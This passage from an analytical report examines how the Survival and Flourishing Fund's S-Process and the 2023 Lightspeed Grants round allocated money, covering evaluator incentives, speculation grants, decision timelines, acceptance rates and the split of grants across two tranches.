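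Habryka said Lightcone had settled on refunds after trying many variations, and admitted that the method rests on "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible" assumptions. Both rules have the advantage of never comparing A's numbers with B's. Evaluators use the scale so differently that, according to Mowshowitz, their figures mean little except as a rank order.

Neither rule lets funders share costs with anybody outside the round. This was a problem between SFF and Lightspeed in 2023, because the two rounds had different evaluators but similar applicants, and Tallinn was the largest funder of both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains that Lightspeed therefore set its amounts first, and that SFF's evaluators and funders decided how much each organisation should get in total before working out what SFF still had to add. This order prevented Tallinn from paying twice, but SFF could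 not finish until Lightspeed had.

### Leaving a popular project to someone else

The method works well if evaluators are honest about what they want to fund. But A can do better by pretending to have no interest in X. A then gives $80,000 to Y and the remaining $20,000 to some other project, and B pays the full cost of X.

| | X | Y | Z | Other projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are honest | $60,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
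| A leaves out X | $60,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Both leave out X | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |

By hiding an interest in X, A moves $30,000 from Z to projects that A prefers. If B does the same, X gets nothing, although both evaluators think it is the best project on the list. This is the same problem as donor chicken, with evaluators in place of donors.

Refunds make a milder version of the trick less profitable. If A only moves X down to second place, Z loses $10,000 under Lightspeed's rule, compared with $30,000 if the evaluators take turns. To get the full benefit under Lightspeed's rule, A has to leave out a project that everybody else can see is good, which is easier to notice.

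Habryka relies on the funders to notice it. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, who works on the funding platform Manifund, Habryka said that funders should decide after the evaluators have finished, so that the funders can check who has reasoned well and whether anyone is gaming the rankings. A funder who suspects A can send the money through B instead. A funder's opinion of an evaluator matters a lot, because in 2021 the evaluator with the largest share of the money directed about twice as much as the one with the smallest, excluding money they returned for future rounds. A also cannot be sure that B will have enough money to pay for X, which should discourage gaming.

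But a low number for X looks the same whether A is gaming the system or honestly thinks X is a bad project. To tell the difference, a funder has to read A's reasons and perhaps ask questions, but the S-Process appeals to busy donors because other people do most of the reading.

So the method depends a good deal on trust between the evaluators. Mowshowitz described strong temptations in 2021, especially near the end, when everyone could see roughly where the money would go and how a small change to their own numbers would move it, but believed that all the evaluators had tried to follow the spirit of the process. Mowshowitz adds in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that SFF is unusually good at getting people to cooperate and at shutting out those who try to game it. Evaluators who want to be invited back do have a good reason not to game the process, but Mowshowitz's account is an insider's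 impression, and successful gaming would be hard for anyone to spot.

### What funders get from going last

A funder who decides last can also see which grants their money would fund before giving any. Habryka described a slider at the end of the process that a donor can set to $1 million to see the resulting grants, then to $2 million to see what the second million adds. If the evaluators' reasoning is poor, a donor who planned to give $2 million can give $200,000 or nothing.

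Habryka thinks this matters because rich people find it hard to trust a stranger with their fortune. Setting up a foundation means hiring permanent staff and committing money long before the donor knows whether the staff have good judgement. In the S-Process, the donor can watch a whole round before committing any. A new funder might well join even if they would not give the same sum to a fund like the LTFF, where other people choose the grants.

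Letting funders decide last makes the round harder for everyone else. Evaluators may spend weeks ranking projects for a donor who pulls out, and nobody can tell applicants how much money is available. SFF's estimate for its 2023 round ranged from $9 million to $21 million, and the round recommended $9.16 million. Applicants also have to wait after the evaluators' final meeting for busy funders to decide.

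### Why one enthusiast can be enough

In the worked example, Y received $70,000 although B had no interest in it. SFF intended this, and says in its announcements that the S-Process tends to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone likes a little. The founders of Fast Grants had the same preference. This preference suits a field where informed people disagree about which research is useful, because an unusual project needs to convince only one evaluator with enough money.

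The same feature makes it easy to fund a project that most evaluators think is harmful. If B believes Y is dangerous, B can refuse to pay for it and try to persuade A, but B cannot stop the grant. Mowshowitz complained that the calculation barely distinguishes a project someone finds mediocre from one they find terrible. In practice the evaluators did listen to each other, and in 2021, after some of them objected, they dropped several organisations that others had wanted to fund. Mowshowitz suggested letting evaluators enter negative values so that everybody could at least see the objections, though it is not obvious how the software should weigh one person's negative value against another's positive one.

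SFF has tried several ways of recording dissent. In 2019 any evaluator could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant. The funder could still pay the grant, but SFF left it off the published list. The 2021 evaluators unanimously gave up this power because they wanted the list to be complete and worried that anyone who did not use a veto would seem to approve of the grant. Later lists put one asterisk beside a grant for each evaluator who publicly disowns it. The 2023 list had no asterisks, and the list in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) has two beside the Charter Cities Institute.

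In 2024 SFF also added an artificial evaluator that uses the average of everyone's values. It gives some money to projects with broad but lukewarm support, which the basic method tends to underfund. It directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million that SFF recommended that year, so enthusiastic human evaluators still controlled most of the money.

Conflicts of interest matter more under this design than under an ordinary vote. SFF's evaluators declare their conflicts and decide together who must recuse themselves. A recused evaluator can answer questions about the applicant but cannot fund it, so an applicant whose only strong supporter is recused may get nothing. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone's application in 2021 and thought this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

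### How speculation grants began

This process takes time, so SFF started speculation grants for organisations that could not wait. In 2022 SFF and Tallinn chose about 20 volunteers and gave them budgets totalling about $4 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. The volunteers, whom SFF now calls speculators, recommend grants but never receive the money, which SFF pays to the grantees.

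The announcement lists 24 grants of $10,000 to $250,000, totaling about $1.7 million. Some went to AI work, including that of a research group at the University of Louisville, but several went to charities that teach mathematics to young people. SFF warned readers that individuals, not a committee, had chosen these grants, and that the grants might not fit SFF's long-term vision.

After FTX collapsed, SFF doubled the speculators' budgets to help organisations that the collapse had left without funding. A commenter on *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* understood that the budget for SFF's main round was not growing, which would make the extra grants an advance on the next round's money. An advance can still save an organisation that would otherwise run out of cash before the round ends. SFF also advertised the grants on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *SFF Speculation Grants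 as an expedited funding source*, after many organisations emailed to ask for faster funding.

By February 2025 SFF had about 40 speculators with roughly $20 million between them, according to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. Those willing to be named include Habryka, Critch, Mowshowitz and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### How a round settles the account

SFF subtracts a speculation grant from whatever the next round awards, so a project with a speculation grant of *Y* and a round recommendation of *Z* receives a further max(0, *Z* − *Y*). If a project has received $50,000 and the evaluators then recommend $120,000 in total, Tallinn pays the remaining $70,000. If they recommend only $20,000, the project keeps its $50,000 and gets nothing more. Taking the early money therefore never reduces a project's total, as long as the evaluators would have recommended the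 same amount without it.

The round also decides how much money the speculator will control in future. In SFF's example, a speculator with $200,000 gives $50,000 to an institute, leaving $150,000. At the next round, the software uses the evaluators' curves to value that $50,000 on a scale where the best dollar that Tallinn gives in the whole round counts as $1. Suppose the $50,000 is worth $33,000 on this scale.

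Tallinn then chooses a total sum for refilling speculators' budgets. Dividing that sum by the combined value of all the speculation grants under review gives a multiplier, which SFF applies to each grant:

new budget = old budget − grant + (value of grant × multiplier)

With a multiplier of 3, the speculator gets back $99,000 and controls $249,000. If the grant had been worthless, the speculator would have been left with $150,000. At this multiplier, a speculator breaks even on a grant that is worth a third as much per dollar as the best use of money in the round.

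Speculators compete for the refill. If Tallinn sets the total refill equal to what they spent, the programme stays the same size, and those who chose better than average gain at the expense of the rest. When a speculator is also an evaluator, the software removes their numbers before calculating the value of their own grants.

This gives speculators a reason to predict what the next round's evaluators will like, before they know who those evaluators will be. SFF lets them back projects that the evaluators will probably dislike, but a speculator who does this often will run out of money. The programme therefore favours unusual projects less than the round does, because an evaluator in the round can fund a project they like without needing anyone else to agree later.

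The 2024 round offers some evidence about the quality of these quick decisions. Speculators had already given $4.84 million to applicants on that year's list, and evaluators endorsed $3.99 million of it, or 82%. Two grants account for about three-quarters of the amount they did not endorse. Evaluators recommended $32,000 for a laboratory at the Australian National University that had received $480,000, and $53,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had received $260,000.

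The 82% agreement rate probably somewhat overstates how well the speculators chose, though it looks good for decisions that one person could make alone. By 2024 an application needed a speculation grant to be sure of a place in the round, and more than half of the speculation grants on the list were for exactly $10,000 or $20,000. Many of these were probably made just to get the application into the round, and an evaluator who gives an organisation $300,000 automatically endorses the $20,000 it already has. The evaluators also knew that a speculator had backed the project. Their opinion was itself a forecast, made within months of the grant, so the figure measures how often two groups of grantmakers agreed and is weak evidence of what the projects achieved.

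### Quick answers inside a slow round

A speculation grant is quick because one person can approve it without holding a meeting or comparing the project with every other application. The speculator's budget limits the size of mistakes, and the round corrects some of them by paying the project less later or by giving the speculator less to spend.

A quick rejection is harder to get, because even after 39 of 40 speculators have passed on a project, the last may still be considering it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promises no fixed turnaround time. A decision can come a week after the request, or a speculator may wait until after the round's deadline to see who else has applied. As of March 2026, the fund tells applicants that most hear back within a few weeks to a month, and that charities usually have their money about 20 working days after approval. A typical applicant might therefore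 wait between six weeks and two months for the money, which is fast compared with an annual round but slower than the word "instant" suggests.

SFF's quick option also requires more paperwork, because applicants must complete the round's full application and explain why they are in a hurry. Chen, who has helped several projects apply, called it the most complicated application process he had ever seen. Habryka had spent years trying to simplify it.

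Lightspeed kept the mechanism but required less paperwork. Applicants ticked a box marked "Allow venture grants" and briefly explained why they needed an urgent answer. SFF's speculators could then fund them from their existing balances. Lightspeed promised everyone who ticked the box a response within 14 days, and Habryka later said it had kept that promise. The deadline solved the problem of applicants not being told no, because anyone without a venture grant after two weeks knew they had to wait for the main round and could plan for that.

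Lightspeed intended to judge venture grants the way SFF judges speculation grants, raising or lowering each speculator's budget based on how much good the round's evaluators thought the grants had done. Ticking the box for a faster answer did not harm an applicant's chances, but Lightspeed asked people in its launch post to tick it only if speed would help them substantially, because the speculators could not look at every applicant.

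### JJ Hepburn's objection

In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, JJ Hepburn praised Lightspeed overall but thought the S-Process was a strange choice for a fund meant to be fast. As far as Hepburn knew, nobody had ever run it quickly. Everything has to be in place before the calculation can start, so a small problem can hold up the whole round.

In the worked example, nobody can tell whether Y will get $40,000 or $70,000 until B has finished, because Y's grant depends on how much of X's cost B will cover. One evaluator who falls ill or misses a deadline can therefore delay applicants whom that evaluator has never considered. In a fund with rolling applications and one person deciding on each, a late decision about X need not delay Y.

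A computer can do the arithmetic quickly. The delay comes from reading and discussion, which take much longer if every evaluator has to look at every application, as SFF prefers. If five evaluators each spent ten minutes on each of 600 requests, they would need 100 hours apiece before their first meeting. Habryka considers SFF's preference "insane" and thinks evaluators should specialise. That would save a lot of time, but an evaluator who reads only biosecurity applications cannot judge whether the best of them deserves funding more than the best AI project.

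Habryka replied that Hepburn had misunderstood both programmes. He said the S-Process and Lightspeed each include speculation or venture grants, which let a large group of people make quick decisions on their own. Habryka knew of no faster way to decide on a grant, and said the best option for someone who needed money quickly was to ask SFF for a speculation grant. This advice became less useful to advocacy groups in 2026, when SFF blocked such grants to them.

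This answers the objection for applicants whom a speculator chooses to fund, but the others still have to wait for the full S-Process. Habryka's view of that wait has come to sound much like Hepburn's. In 2026 he told Chen that SFF's annual round was "very slow and very heavy" and that the whole point of speculation grants was to keep organisations from having to depend on it.

The S-Process prevents donor chicken among donors in the same round, because the software divides the cost of each grant among them. It is hard to judge how much time this saved in 2023, since most of Lightspeed's money came from Tallinn, and a single donor has no other donors to wait for.

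## What Lightspeed Grants promised in June 2023, and how long decisions took

Habryka launched Lightspeed Grants on 7 June 2023 with $5 million to give away and a deadline of 6 July. The launch post, *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, invited requests from $5,000 to $5 million. The form was supposed to take one to two hours. Most applicants could expect an answer in 30 to 60 days, "around the start of August". Those who opted into venture grants, the fast option funded by SFF's speculators, could expect one within 14 days.

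Lightcone planned to announce the main decisions on 6 August, 60 days after the launch and 31 days after the deadline, which is where the range of 30 to 60 days comes from. People who applied early therefore had a longer wait, but all applicants knew the planned date.

### Terms and aims

Individuals, nonprofits and projects without charitable status could all apply. Hack Club Bank, an outside organisation, would act as fiscal sponsor where necessary, for a fee. Lightspeed would pay for a PhD, or for someone's salary if their work benefited the public enough to satisfy the American tax authorities. Habryka was mainly looking for projects that would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, prevent new pathogens, improve the reasoning of important decision-makers or uncover overlooked considerations about the future, though he expected to fund a few others.

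As a guide, he listed seven grants from the LTFF and SFF that he thought were particularly good. The smallest was $13,000 for a group of scientists developing a COVID vaccine that people could give themselves, and the largest was $524,000 for an AI safety research organisation. The median was $82,000, a year's salary for someone making videos about AI safety. The seven grants averaged about $176,000, and Lightspeed's budget would have paid for 28 grants of that size.

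About five evaluators would judge the applications. Lightcone and the funders chose them for their general reasoning ability and for knowing many of the likely applicants or their references.

Habryka wanted applicants to have to explain little more than why their project was a good idea and why they were the right people to do it, and he wanted most of them to get an answer within two weeks. He set a less ambitious target for the first round, while Lightcone was learning, so only venture applicants were promised an answer within 14 days.

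Habryka also wanted to offer new donors an alternative to setting up a foundation or giving to a fund like the LTFF. Lightspeed would let donors read the applications themselves and either rely on its evaluators or bring their own. Habryka promised to reply to interested donors within 24 hours. He expected many more donors because public concern about AI was growing. One commenter thought a central fundraising effort could raise at least $10 million. Habryka later said that the main purpose of Lightspeed had been to bring in donors besides Tallinn.

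### What applicants filled in

Austin Chen's application on behalf of Manifund is public. Chen, in *Manifund Regranting Program*, requested $500,000, mostly to give budgets to "5-20 offbeat individuals" who would then choose grants of their own. Apart from contact details and the type of organisation, the form had fields for:

- a CV and references
- a one-sentence description
- a summary of the project
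- its goals
- the applicant's track record
- the amount requested and how it would be spent
- whether the applicant needed a faster response.

Chen's answers about the project come to fewer than 300 words, which is very little for half a million dollars. The budget has three lines: about 60% for new regrantors, 30% to top up the good ones and 10% for operations. An hour would be plenty of time to write both.

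But Chen's application was unusually easy to assess. His summary linked to a longer public announcement, and his reference was Linchuan Zhang of the LTFF. His previous project, the forecasting site Manifold Markets, was one of the seven examples in Habryka's launch post. An evaluator could check his one-sentence track record from memory but would have to research a stranger's.

Other features of the form saved applicants time. A commenter on *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* thanked Habryka for making it highly compatible with the LTFF's, which let people reuse what they had already written. Applicants needed only a rough budget breakdown and could give a range or several scenarios. Lightcone also held two-hour video calls every Thursday until the deadline, where people who tended to procrastinate or agonise over applications could fill in the form and ask questions.

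Applicants could edit their answers until the evaluation ended, which mattered to anyone who might receive other funding in the meantime. Lightcone ran the form on Airtable, an online database service, and discovered that applicants could see who else had access. To fix this, it made people request access and wait for approval, which made editing less smooth than planned. One applicant trying to make last-minute changes asked in the launch thread whether the delay was a bug.

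### Objections in the launch thread

Habryka replied to the commenter who doubted that Lightspeed would answer on time, and called the commenter's criticism fair. He was "quite confident" about the start of August because the date was built into the evaluation process. He also thought Lightcone would answer venture applicants within 14 days, but warned that this might mean rejecting a lot of them. Speculators who run out of time can meet the deadline by rejecting applications, so meeting it would not prove that they had considered each one carefully.

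The same commenter doubted the one-to-two-hour estimate. People who planned to live on the grant had to ask for enough to cover payroll costs, including self-employment taxes. Working out how a foreign country taxes a grant from an American charity could easily take longer than the rest of the form. Habryka suggested applying anyway, since most people would have a rough idea of their tax position, but agreed that working it out exactly could take much longer than two hours. A rough figure is enough for an evaluator, but a grantee who guesses too low has to cover the shortfall.

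A colleague on Habryka's LessWrong team liked the project but thought "Lightspeed" should mean money in about 24 hours, and that "Quite Fast Grants" would be more accurate. Someone else proposed "Lightweight Grants" because the short application form was more distinctive than the speed. JJ Hepburn thought it unwise to name a product after the thing everyone else in the market is failing at, because people then expect too much. The name suited the venture option better than the main round, which most applicants would have to rely on.

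Another commenter, Ian David Moss, was confused about how Lightspeed differed from SFF, since the main funder, the method and the source of the venture grants were the same, and the only obvious difference was the turnaround time.

Habryka agreed that Lightspeed was a kind of spinoff. He wanted different grantmaking methods to compete for money from Tallinn and other funders, and expected the two programmes to grow apart in later rounds, when Lightspeed would have its own venture grantmakers. For the moment, the important difference was that Lightspeed shared no evaluators with the previous or next SFF round, so he thought it was well worth applying to both.

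Two sets of reviewers often disagree about the same application, so this gave applicants a real second chance, which was worth an hour or two of their time.

### The calendar

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since launch | Days since deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 June | Launch | 0 | – |
| 6 July | Applications close | 29 | 0 |
| 20 July | Last 14-day answers due | 43 | 14 |
| 29 July | Lightcone emails venture applicants to end venture granting | 52 | 23 |
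| 6 August | Main decisions due | 60 | 31 |
| 8 August | Lightcone emails decisions, including at least some refusals | 62 | 33 |
| 14 August | Decisions expected, according to the 29 July email | 68 | 39 |
| 31 August | Money sent by now, according to the same email | 85 | 56 |

The dates for 14 and 31 August are forecasts. Emmanuel Nnadi, who had applied for money to monitor wastewater for disease in places without central sewers, quoted them in the launch thread from an email Lightcone had sent to more than 200 people. The email went to everyone who had asked to be considered for both a venture grant and the main round. About a third of all applicants had chosen this option, although Habryka had asked people to do so only if a quick answer would help them substantially.

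The forecast of 14 August was eight days later than the original date. Some applicants may have expected the later date from the start, because the urgency question in Chen's copy of the form reads "Do you need a response faster than mid-August?" However, the copy is undated, so Lightcone could have changed the wording after the launch.

### Whether venture applicants heard within 14 days

Habryka told a commenter that the 14 days ran from submission, so even people who applied on the last day should have had an answer by 20 July. He later said that Lightcone had told everyone within two weeks whether they would get a venture grant. At least one applicant heard within a week.

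The 29 July email is hard to reconcile with his account. Lightcone told applicants in that email that "the time for venture granting is now over" and that any grant would come through the main round. By then, even the last person to apply had waited 23 days. If this was the first answer unsuccessful venture applicants received, all of them got it at least nine days late.

Lightcone might have told them earlier that no speculator had chosen their project, in which case the email only made that refusal final. But the email's wording suggests that speculators could still make grants until about then, and nobody in the launch thread mentions an earlier refusal. Habryka may also have been thinking mainly of the people who got venture grants, or he may have counted two weeks of silence as an answer.

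If the option was really open until late July, hearing nothing would not have reliably meant a refusal. Under the terms of the launch post, someone who applied on 20 June and had heard nothing by 4 July should have given up on a quick grant and started making other plans. But a speculator could apparently still have funded them three weeks later.

The evidence indicates only that some people got very quick decisions, and that Lightcone formally ended the venture option late for those who did not. It is unclear how many of the 200 had heard anything before 29 July. A few applicants' emails from June and July would probably settle it.

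### Whether the main decisions were late

Lightcone nearly met its target date for rejections. Habryka said in August that it had rejected the vast majority of unsuccessful applicants on time, and it sent Nnadi a decision on 8 August, two days late. Only people who applied on the first two days of applications would have waited more than 60 days for a decision sent that day.

Applicants had some warning of bad news. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, posted on 19 July, Wentworth (2023) reported hearing that Lightspeed had received far more promising applications than it could fund. One applicant summarised the rejection email in a comment on the post, including the number of applications and the total amount requested. These figures at least helped applicants judge whether they had been rejected because of their project or because there was so little money. Lightcone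 later raised more money and reversed some of the rejections.

Nnadi never got the email of 8 August. After hearing nothing for several months, he wrote in the launch thread that he assumed he had been turned down but wondered whether the silence was an oversight. Habryka found that the email had bounced, apologised and sent him the contents privately. Nnadi's wait is therefore little evidence of how long the evaluators took to decide. But he still waited months, and a fund that sends hundreds of decisions on one day needs to check for bounced emails.

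Successful applicants waited longer than unsuccessful ones. When one of them pointed out that 6 August had passed without an announcement, Habryka said the main holdup was getting the funders to decide how much to give and which evaluators to give it through. He had allowed about a week for this and now expected it to take about three. He could not easily reach Tallinn, who had been busy with other last-minute opportunities. With the total still undecided, Habryka guessed that the round would distribute between $5 million and $10 million.

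The number of applications caused a smaller delay. Habryka made mistakes running the round under that workload, and the evaluators had to redo some of their figures and add a few evaluations. He thought this would have added about four days even if the funders had been quick.

Habryka's two aims conflicted. Lightspeed attracted donors by letting them decide last and change their minds about the amount, but successful applicants then had to wait for Tallinn, who was busy. More evaluators or a shorter form would not have shortened that wait. Lightcone could have asked Tallinn to commit a minimum sum in advance and announced the strongest grants on 6 August, but that would have reduced the flexibility meant to appeal to donors.

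To reduce the uncertainty, Habryka offered to tell applicants how likely they were to get a grant. For some, the chance was 95% or more. An applicant with those odds could reasonably turn down another job, though signing a lease might still be too risky.

The date when successful applicants heard back isn't public. If the funders took two weeks longer than planned, the decisions would have come around 20 August, 45 days after the application deadline. This fits Habryka's later recollection that Lightcone announced the results on the planned date, "or maybe a week or two later", after a small hiccup.

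### Whether the round was fast

Hepburn remembered decisions taking "much longer than expected", but thought they were still fairly quick overall and that Lightcone had handled the delay very well. Habryka thought Lightcone had generally kept to its timetable or extended it only mildly. They may be describing the same few weeks. Refusals were about two days late and acceptances about two weeks late, and someone counting on a grant would naturally remember the longer delay.

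They also judge timing differently. Hepburn thinks certainty matters more than speed, and says in *Uncommon career advice* that a decision due in 30 days that comes in 35 is worse than one due in 90 days that comes in 85. The second applicant waits 50 days longer but can rely on the date. By this standard, Lightspeed was right to publish a date and to warn venture applicants of the delay a week before that date, but wrong to miss it for the applicants it was about to fund.

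A typical applicant to Lightspeed's main round waited about as long for a decision as an applicant to the LTFF, or slightly longer. Applicants whom Lightspeed refused on 8 August had waited 33 days if they applied at the deadline and 62 if they applied at the launch. The LTFF's median wait was 29 days and its mean was 54, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*.

Lightspeed did better at avoiding the very long waits that some LTFF applicants faced. Almost everyone seems to have had an answer within about two and a half months of the launch, apart from Nnadi and anyone else whose email bounced. However, Lightspeed had to keep this up for only one round, while the LTFF received new applications every week.

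The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) set a target of the end of September for distributing money, one month after Lightspeed's. Getting money a month earlier helps someone living on savings, but the difference is smaller than the two names suggest.

### When the money arrived

The applicant who got a decision on a fast grant within a week was still waiting for the cheque two months later. This applicant could wait, but said that others might have to plan around such a delay or be badly hurt by it, and argued that funders should care more about reliability than speed.

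Habryka said that Lightcone had not finished setting up the legal and financial side of the venture programme. Once it had, he expected to send money reliably within a day or two. In the meantime, he offered to advance money to anyone with a venture grant who needed it, and had tried to contact people he thought might need it. An advance helps those who ask, but some people would rather use up their savings than tell a new funder they are short of money.

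This was a serious weakness in the fastest part of the programme. Someone who applies for an urgent grant usually needs the money more than the decision, and two months is longer than the LTFF's median wait for a decision. Paying quickly was harder for Lightspeed than for Fast Grants because it often paid individuals, some in countries that were hard to send money to. The form had a checkbox warning applicants in China and India about this, and Habryka considered adding Russia.

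The only published payment date for the main round is the forecast in the 29 July email that money would go out by the end of August. The funders took longer to decide than Habryka had planned, so some payments may well have been later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists Lightspeed's grants in the results of its own 2023 round, without payment dates. For most of the individual projects, it refers readers to a separate Lightspeed announcement for the grant's purpose and the name of the receiving charity. Lightcone gave that announcement low priority after SFF had published the amounts.

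One grantee received some of her money much later. Elizabeth Van Nostrand's *EVN general support application* lists two follow-up grants from Lightspeed under April 2024, nine months after the deadline: $35,000 for work on vegan nutrition and $3,000 for a study of how scientific fields develop. SFF's list shows her receiving the same two sums in Lightspeed's second batch of grants, on top of $25,000 and $16,300 in the first. Lightcone had not promised her the extra money in June 2023, so it wasn't late in the way a missing venture payment was. April could also be when she learned of the grants, with the payment coming later still.

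## Who applied to Lightspeed Grants and what was funded

Lightcone announced a budget of $5 million for the Lightspeed Grants round, which drew about 600 requests. At the default size, meaning the applicants' ordinary requests, these totaled about $150 million, or about thirty times the budget. At the maximum size, they totaled about $350 million.

The average default request was therefore about $250,000. Habryka described the distribution as somewhat heavy-tailed, so a minority of large requests pulled the average up and the typical applicant asked for less. The $350 million figure is a weaker measure of need because applicants had good reason to name a high maximum. Mowshowitz had noticed at SFF that the S-Process tends to give more to people who could use more.

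### Too little money or too few good projects

A funder may reject most of its applicants because it lacks money or because it lacks applications worth funding. A new donor's million dollars will fund projects about as good as the last ones funded if the funder was short of money, but worse ones if it was short of good applications.

Habryka thought Lightspeed had too little money. Among the applications, he found $15 million to $20 million of grants that he would have made at the funding bar he had used at SFF and the LTFF. He guessed that with more time he would have found another $5 million to $10 million. Together that is $20 million to $30 million, or 13% to 20% of what applicants had asked for at default size. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, about a third to a half of what he would have funded at that bar.

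These are one person's quick estimates, and he had reasons to favor them. In June, before he had seen all the applications, he wrote in the comments on *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* that there would very likely be more good applications than the funding could cover. He was also looking for more donors at the time, and donors like to hear that good projects are going unfunded.

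His old bar may also have been too low for 2023. The LTFF had raised its bar at the end of 2022 to a level that 28% of its grants from earlier that year would have missed. Taking 28% off Habryka's estimate leaves $14 million to $22 million, which is still well above what Lightspeed gave. The LTFF's own experience that summer points the same way, since it was holding back grants that had already passed evaluation. (Habryka was one of its managers, so the two observations are not fully independent.)

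In its round in the second half of 2023, SFF recommended about $5.1 million for eleven organisations that Lightspeed was also backing. Some of the good requests that Lightspeed could not afford to fund in full therefore received money within the same year, much of it from the same donor.

Habryka's guess is one of the few direct estimates of how much the round missed because of its speed. If it is right, he read too quickly and overlooked between 20% and 40% of good requests, measured by the amount of money requested. Lightspeed could not afford all the good projects he did find, so overlooking others did harm only where a missed project was better than a funded one. Nobody has tried to work out how often that happened.

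### An applicant's chances

Lightspeed had a budget of $5 million and received requests for $150 million, so it could grant about 3% of the money requested. The share of applications it funded was about five times as high. One rejected applicant, using the figures in the rejection email, mistook the 3% for the share of applications Lightspeed could fund.

| What is compared | Calculation | Share |
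| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced budget and default requests | $5M of $150M | 3.3% |
| Final recommendations and default requests | $9.62M of $150M | 6.4% |
| Final recommendations and maximum requests | $9.62M of $350M | 2.7% |
| Grants listed and requests received | 95 of about 600 | 16% |

The budget nearly doubled after the applicant did that calculation, but most of the difference comes from the size of the grants. The average grant was about $101,000, well under half the average default request. Lightspeed probably both favoured small requests and gave many people only part of what they wanted, though most of the amounts that successful applicants requested are not public.

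About one in six applicants therefore received funding, less than half the LTFF's acceptance rate of 37.4% over the sixteen months to April 2023. The two applicant pools differed, and the LTFF had much more money available during 2022 than it did by summer 2023.

### The 95 grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published Lightspeed's grants as a column in its own results for the second half of 2023. The column's 95 entries above zero add up to $9,623,415, which matches the announced total, so the list of amounts seems complete. The list does not include Manifund, for which Chen had requested $500,000.

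Each entry is a project, and some recipients have several. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement, has three, each for a different team.

The median grant was $54,900, between the LTFF's median of $23,000 in 2022 and SFF's of $216,000. Grants ranged from $1,000 to $493,000. The 17 grants of $200,000 or more made up 55% of the money, and the 47 smallest made up 11%. Lightspeed spread its money across more projects than Habryka's launch post had suggested. His seven examples of good grants averaged $176,000, and at that size $9.62 million would have paid for about 55 projects.

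The largest grant went to Orthogonal, an alignment research group. FAR AI, which studies how to make AI systems robust and easier to understand, received the second largest, $472,577. A project on AI safety litigation received $404,200, Palisade Research $401,627, and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience $339,900.

Five grants were smaller than $5,000, the minimum request, and two of them were for exactly $1,000. The software can produce such small grants because it moves on to another project as soon as the next dollar looks more useful there, but they are less useful to an applicant who needs at least $5,000 to do the work. SFF's version of the S-Process had the same problem with small projects.

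The names of the entries give a rough idea of what Lightspeed paid for:

| Type of work | Grants | Total | Share of money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI safety research | 33 | $4.05M | 42% |
| Training, events, outreach and community | 24 | $1.93M | 20% |
| Policy, law and public campaigns | 15 | $1.88M | 20% |
| Biosecurity, other research, regranting and unclear | 23 | $1.77M | 18% |

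Technical research received the largest share of the funding, much of it in grants to individuals or very small teams. Some entries could go in a different row, but no reasonable sorting would change the overall breakdown much.

The launch post listed preventing new pathogens as one of the aims, but few of the grantees' names suggest biosecurity work. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, got $32,930 from Lightspeed and $803,000 from SFF. Lightspeed's evaluators may have seen few good biosecurity applications or known that SFF would fund SecureDNA.

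Campaigns to pause AI development also received little funding. PauseAI and two projects with "moratorium" in their names together received $138,900, about 1.4% of the total, while the litigation project received almost three times as much.

Four of the seven earlier grants that Habryka had cited as examples of good grants went to people or programmes that appear again in the table, including FAR AI. Applicants who resembled his examples evidently had a good chance. This could mean that his examples were useful guidance, or that the round mostly backed people grantmakers already knew. It is hard to tell which without the names of the rejected applicants.

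### Two tranches

Lightspeed made its recommendations in two tranches. Tranche 1 came to $5.67 million, a little over the announced budget, and covered 68 entries in the table. Lightcone then raised more money, and tranche 2 added $3.95 million.

| Use of tranche 2 | Entries | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increases to grants from tranche 1 | 51 | $2.04M |
| Grants to projects with nothing in tranche 1 | 27 | $1.92M |

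Another 17 entries kept their tranche 1 grant without an increase. Many of the increases were small, and eight were exactly $1,000. A few were very large. The grant to Epistea, a Czech organisation, rose from $40,000 to $229,000, and Palisade's rose from $195,500 to $401,627.

Habryka later said that the new money had reversed some rejections. Those projects are among the 27 that received nothing in tranche 1. Probably not all 27 had been rejected first, because some were also waiting for decisions from SFF, so 27 is best treated as an upper limit on the number of reversals.

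Several of them were individual researchers, who would have welcomed a late reversal but found it awkward if they had already taken another job. But all three grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, worth $405,000, also came entirely from tranche 2, as did a $12,000 grant to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Both organisations were large for the field and probably depended less on a quick answer.

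Comparing how the projects in tranches 1 and 2 turned out could help settle whether the round was short of money or of good projects, but nobody has published that comparison. The evaluators had given the 27 projects in tranche 2 lower priority for funding. If those projects did about as well as the ones in tranche 1, Lightspeed had more good projects than it could fund, and Habryka was right to look for more donors. If they did much worse, the good applications were already running out at $5 million or $6 million.

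### Which money counted twice

Some applicants had already received speculation grants from SFF, and some had applied to both the Lightspeed and SFF rounds. SFF handled the double applications by setting its own amounts after Lightspeed's, but this did not address the speculation grants.

In four cases the speculation grant was big enough to swallow part of Lightspeed's recommendation. The rule for these was:

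total to pay = tranche 1 + the larger of (speculation grant) and (tranche 2 + SFF recommendation)

| Organisation | Tranche 1 | Tranche 2 | SFF round | Speculation grant | Total to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonal | $438,000 | $55,000 | $0 | $275,000 | $713,000 |
| SERI MATS | $0 | $297,818 | $48,000 | $885,000 | $885,000 |
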